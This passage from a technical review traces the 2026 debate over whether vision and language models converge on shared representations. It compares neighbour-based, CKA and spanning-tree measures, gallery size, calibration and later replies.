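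They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, a refinement of the Platonic one, because two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour. To check whether models agree on short distances, they used RBF CKA with a small bandwidth and found no alignment after calibration. This test is narrow because a few very close pairs of inputs can determine the score at such a bandwidth.

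The result concerns whether vision and language models share more global structure as they improve, and it is less absolute than the summary suggests. Calibrated CKA still had a correlation of 0.45 with language ability, and the question remains open. The models do share some global structure, since all 204 pairs scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN.

### A gallery of 15 million images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images are the closest 1%, which is not very local. In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, or galleries, of up to 15 million captioned images. They compared DINOv2 with a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model.

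| Neighbours counted | mKNN, gallery of 1,024 | mKNN, gallery of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The score stayed stable when k was set to 1% of the gallery size (k = n/100). Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

The best evidence from Koepke and colleagues is a control in which pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the enlarged galleries, so a bigger gallery doesn't destroy neighbour overlap by itself. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million images, so some fine-grained agreement remains. But identical representations would agree at every scale, and most of the surviving matches they show are near-duplicates that their filter missed.

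The trend also depended on the size of the gallery. With a million images and k = 10, better language models no longer scored clearly higher against DINOv2. At k = n/100, the trend returned. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues was in fact coarse. They are right about the scale, but this doesn't explain why calibration weakened the CKA trend but not the mKNN trend, since both were measured on the same 1,024 images.

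Shi and colleagues replied that the fall in scores comes at least partly from the change of scale (see the section on nearest neighbours). Both groups found stable scores at a fixed k/n and falling scores at a fixed k, but they disagree about whether agreement at a coarse scale should count as convergence. The idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis requires agreement at every scale.

### Newer models, richer captions and many-to-many data

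Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend holds for newer models. They tested 55 language models, fitted a line to the ones from the 2024 study, and extended it to models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original set, on at least one benchmark. They scored the line's predictions for these newer models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if the line predicts worse than the newer models' average would.

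| Measure of language ability | R² for newer models |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 0.30 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.49 |
| Four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge | −1.75 to −0.58 |

Leaving out models with extra training for instructions or reasoning didn't restore the trend on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. A negative R² shows that the old line fits poorly, but not that alignment has stopped rising. Koepke and colleagues say the plots hint at saturation, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence supports. They kept DINOv2 as the vision model, and although the result held for all four of its sizes, a better vision model might allow higher alignment. On the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in pretraining, the trend partly held with mKNN but not with calibrated CKA.

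Short captions could also hold scores down, so the same study gave ImageNet photographs captions of up to 500 words, written by a language model. Scores rose with caption length up to 100–250 words, then changed little. At those lengths, linear CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its value between two vision models. The same ratio was only 51–58% for RSA, which here is the rank correlation between two tables of distances. RSA between vision and language models was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues used only the three strongest components of each model, and 0.55 when they used all of them. Models of the same kind still agreed after the researchers added the weaker components, so those components aren't just noise.

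This fits what we know about linear CKA, which the strongest components dominate. It fits less well with a simple division into shared coarse structure and unshared detail. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of its value between two vision models. Across class averages it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, vision and language models agree about as well on detail as on coarse structure, relative to pairs of vision models, so the gallery experiment is stronger evidence for the division.

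Finally, real data rarely match one image with one caption. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each prompt. They counted a match whenever the neighbour belonged to the right original item, even if it was a different caption or image. mKNN still fell as they added captions or images, including at k = n/100. When a caption has several images, each image's nearest neighbours are other images for that caption, but the caption's nearest neighbour must belong to a different item. A version of mKNN that adapts k to the local density stayed stable. The fall is therefore a weakness of mKNN rather than evidence against convergence, and Koepke and colleagues interpret it that way.

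### Spanning trees as a global score

mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN is local and ignores the lengths of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out in September that Gröger and colleagues' comparison can't tell which of the two matters. They wanted a global score that ignores lengths, and built one from minimum spanning trees.

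A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. To build it:

1. Sort all pairs of inputs by distance.
2. Starting from the shortest, link each pair unless existing links already connect the two inputs.
3. Stop when every input is connected.

The score is the share of links that two representations have in common. With the same calibration, each of the same 204 pairs scored above chance, and scores generally rose with model size. You et al. concluded that convergence extends to global structure.

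They then gave each shared link, or each shared neighbour, a weight that depends on how well its two lengths agree:

weight = exp(−|log(d_X/d_Y)| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are the lengths in the two representations after rescaling each to a common size. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.39.

| Tolerance τ | Share of the mKNN score left | Share of the tree score left |
|---|---|---|
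| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The steep fall at the bottom of the table is nearly automatic, because when τ is small, only links with almost equal lengths count, and for any smooth spread of differences their number shrinks in proportion to τ. You and colleagues recognise that stricter weights must lower the scores, and base their argument on the trends. The rise with model size also flattened as they made τ smaller, for both neighbours and trees. They therefore conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, at both scales, and much less on distances.

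The claim that trees measure global structure is the argument's weak point. The tree score and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs, which could mean that two kinds of structure converge together or that the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

Shi and colleagues argued for the second reading. They used the fact that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. If a tree left that link out, we could add it and remove a longer link at the same input to get a shorter tree. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any minimum spanning tree. In Pair B, the trees for both X and Y link input 1 to 2 and input 3 to 4. The third link, which joins the two clusters, is 1–3 or 2–4 in X but 1–4 or 2–3 in Y. The trees share two of their three links, both between nearest neighbours.

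On 2,047 Wikipedia images and 136 pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the two models' trees shared, and 84–85% of all the links in each tree. A link between groups was therefore roughly three-quarters as likely to be shared as a nearest-neighbour link. In nearly all pairs, the models still shared more links between groups than chance would give, so there is some agreement beyond nearest neighbours. It is doubtful how global this agreement is, because with about 320 links between groups among 2,047 images, the average group has only six or seven members.

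The evidence is thinner for the claim by You and colleagues that convergence grows with model size. For the BLOOMZ family at the last layer, Shi and colleagues measured a trend of 0.57 in the links between groups, but with five model sizes this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Their data neither confirm nor rule out global convergence in this sense.

### Calibrating the best layer can reverse a trend

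Shi and colleagues also questioned the result that started the argument. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold for a calibrated maximum (see the section on unrelated representations), so calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. Shi and colleagues tested this for linear CKA in four families of language models. The trends are again average rank correlations with model size.

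| Language models | Number of sizes | Raw trend | Calibrated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063, so calibrated scores still increased with model size. Shi and colleagues could forecast the thresholds from each model's features alone. For Pythia, the forecasts were precise enough to predict which of two model pairs would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were right.

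The trends themselves are less certain, since those for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rest on only three model sizes each. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibration would lower the Pythia trend by at least 0.10, but it did not. They also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep a positive trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the trend fell to −0.88. Taking the maximum first is therefore not the whole explanation, and subtracting chance levels that grow with model size can be enough to remove a positive trend.

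It is more useful to compare models at a layer chosen in advance. At mid depth and at the last layer, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families. Gröger and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out global convergence, and Shi and colleagues call the question open. Their results don't show that it happens either, since the mid-depth trend for BLOOMZ reversed when they left out clipping. Gröger and colleagues' warning still holds that a rise in raw CKA is poor evidence that two models are becoming more alike when the chance level grows as fast as the score.

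Beyond rescaling and adding a constant, a monotone distortion of the distances explains almost none of the difference between these models at mid depth, as the section on nearest neighbours reported, and only 0.12% at the last layer. The order of the distances differs between the models too. A larger monotone distortion could also have reconciled a strong mKNN trend with a weak CKA trend, because it lowers CKA but not mKNN.

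### The five protocols side by side

| Study | Main scores | k and n | Layers | Preprocessing | Calibration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | mKNN | k = 10, n = 1,024 | Best pair | Clipping, then unit length | None | Models converge on a shared model of reality |
| Gröger and colleagues | CKA, Procrustes, mKNN | k = 10, n = 1,024 | Best pair | Clipping, then unit length | Best pair, against shuffled inputs | Only neighbourhoods converge |
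| Koepke and colleagues | mKNN, with CKA and RSA on ImageNet | k = 1, 10 and n/100, n up to 15 million | Best pair on the 1,024 images | Unit length, then clipping | None for the gallery test | Models share only coarse structure |
| You and colleagues | mKNN, spanning trees | k = 10, n = 1,024 | Best pair | Clipping, then unit length | Best pair, against shuffled inputs | Relations converge locally and globally, distances much less |
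| Shi and colleagues | mKNN, spanning trees, CKA | k = 1, 10 and 100, n from 256 to 16,384 | Mid depth, last, and best pair | With and without clipping | Several versions, including none | The studies used different criteria, and global convergence is open |

Changing a single setting can change the answer. Koepke and colleagues used the same score as Huh and colleagues, with k = 10, but the trend disappeared when the gallery grew to a million items. Gröger and colleagues used the same models, images and calibration as You and colleagues but a different global score, and only one group found global convergence. Shi and colleagues calibrated linear CKA, as Gröger and colleagues did, but the trend depended on whether they searched for the best layers or fixed them beforehand.

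Shi and colleagues explain this by ordering the criteria by strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances. Agreement on order in turn implies agreement on neighbours and on spanning trees, but neither of these implies the other. These implications are guaranteed only when agreement is perfect. When scores are as low as 0.16, two models can meet a lenient threshold on a stronger criterion and still miss a strict threshold on a weaker one.

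### Replies since October 2026

The best new test of the coarse-structure claim, *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), changes the captions rather than the gallery. It replaces every caption with a similar one from another image. Human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong, yet CKA and neighbour agreement kept most of their margin. Either score can therefore stay high when hardly any image has its correct caption. The main experiments use two collections with short captions, which may make wrong captions harder to detect.

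Matching images to text without any known pairs gives a similar result. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, rotated one model's representations to fit the other's using only their shared geometry. On COCO, the correct match ranked behind 15% of the candidates on average, compared with 50% for random guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. Debiased CKA, a global score, predicted this method's success better than mKNN did at k = 10.

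Natural photographs may also be an easy case. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, tried to align models without paired examples on five datasets and succeeded only on COCO. The other four included environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. In the medical images, the directions shared with text carried the smallest fraction of the variance. Linear CKA favours high-variance directions, so it can easily miss such a relationship. The relationship can still be useful. With 200 pairs of CT scans and reports, a ridge regression between the two models beat a model trained end to end on scans and reports.

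*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) points out that the highest score over all layer pairs hides which layers and dimensions produce the alignment. It also examines how captions affect the relationship between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models. If more informative captions restored the trend for newer models, the short Wikipedia captions would partly explain the saturation that Koepke and colleagues describe.

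CKA and mKNN can agree when both are corrected for chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how language models from different families relate words. It finds the same ordering of alignment across depth and model size with debiased CKA as with chance-corrected mKNN. These comparisons are between language models, so they don't settle the dispute about vision, but they make a general split between local and global convergence less likely.

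A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the representation of one observation from that of another. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters aligned with DINOv2 better than every language model tested, including one with 72 billion. The JEPA's training pairs directly identify which texts belong to the same scene, whereas ordinary language models have to infer this from predicting the next word. The result is good evidence that the right training data can produce a shared geometry, and it counts against the idea that scale is the main way to produce one.
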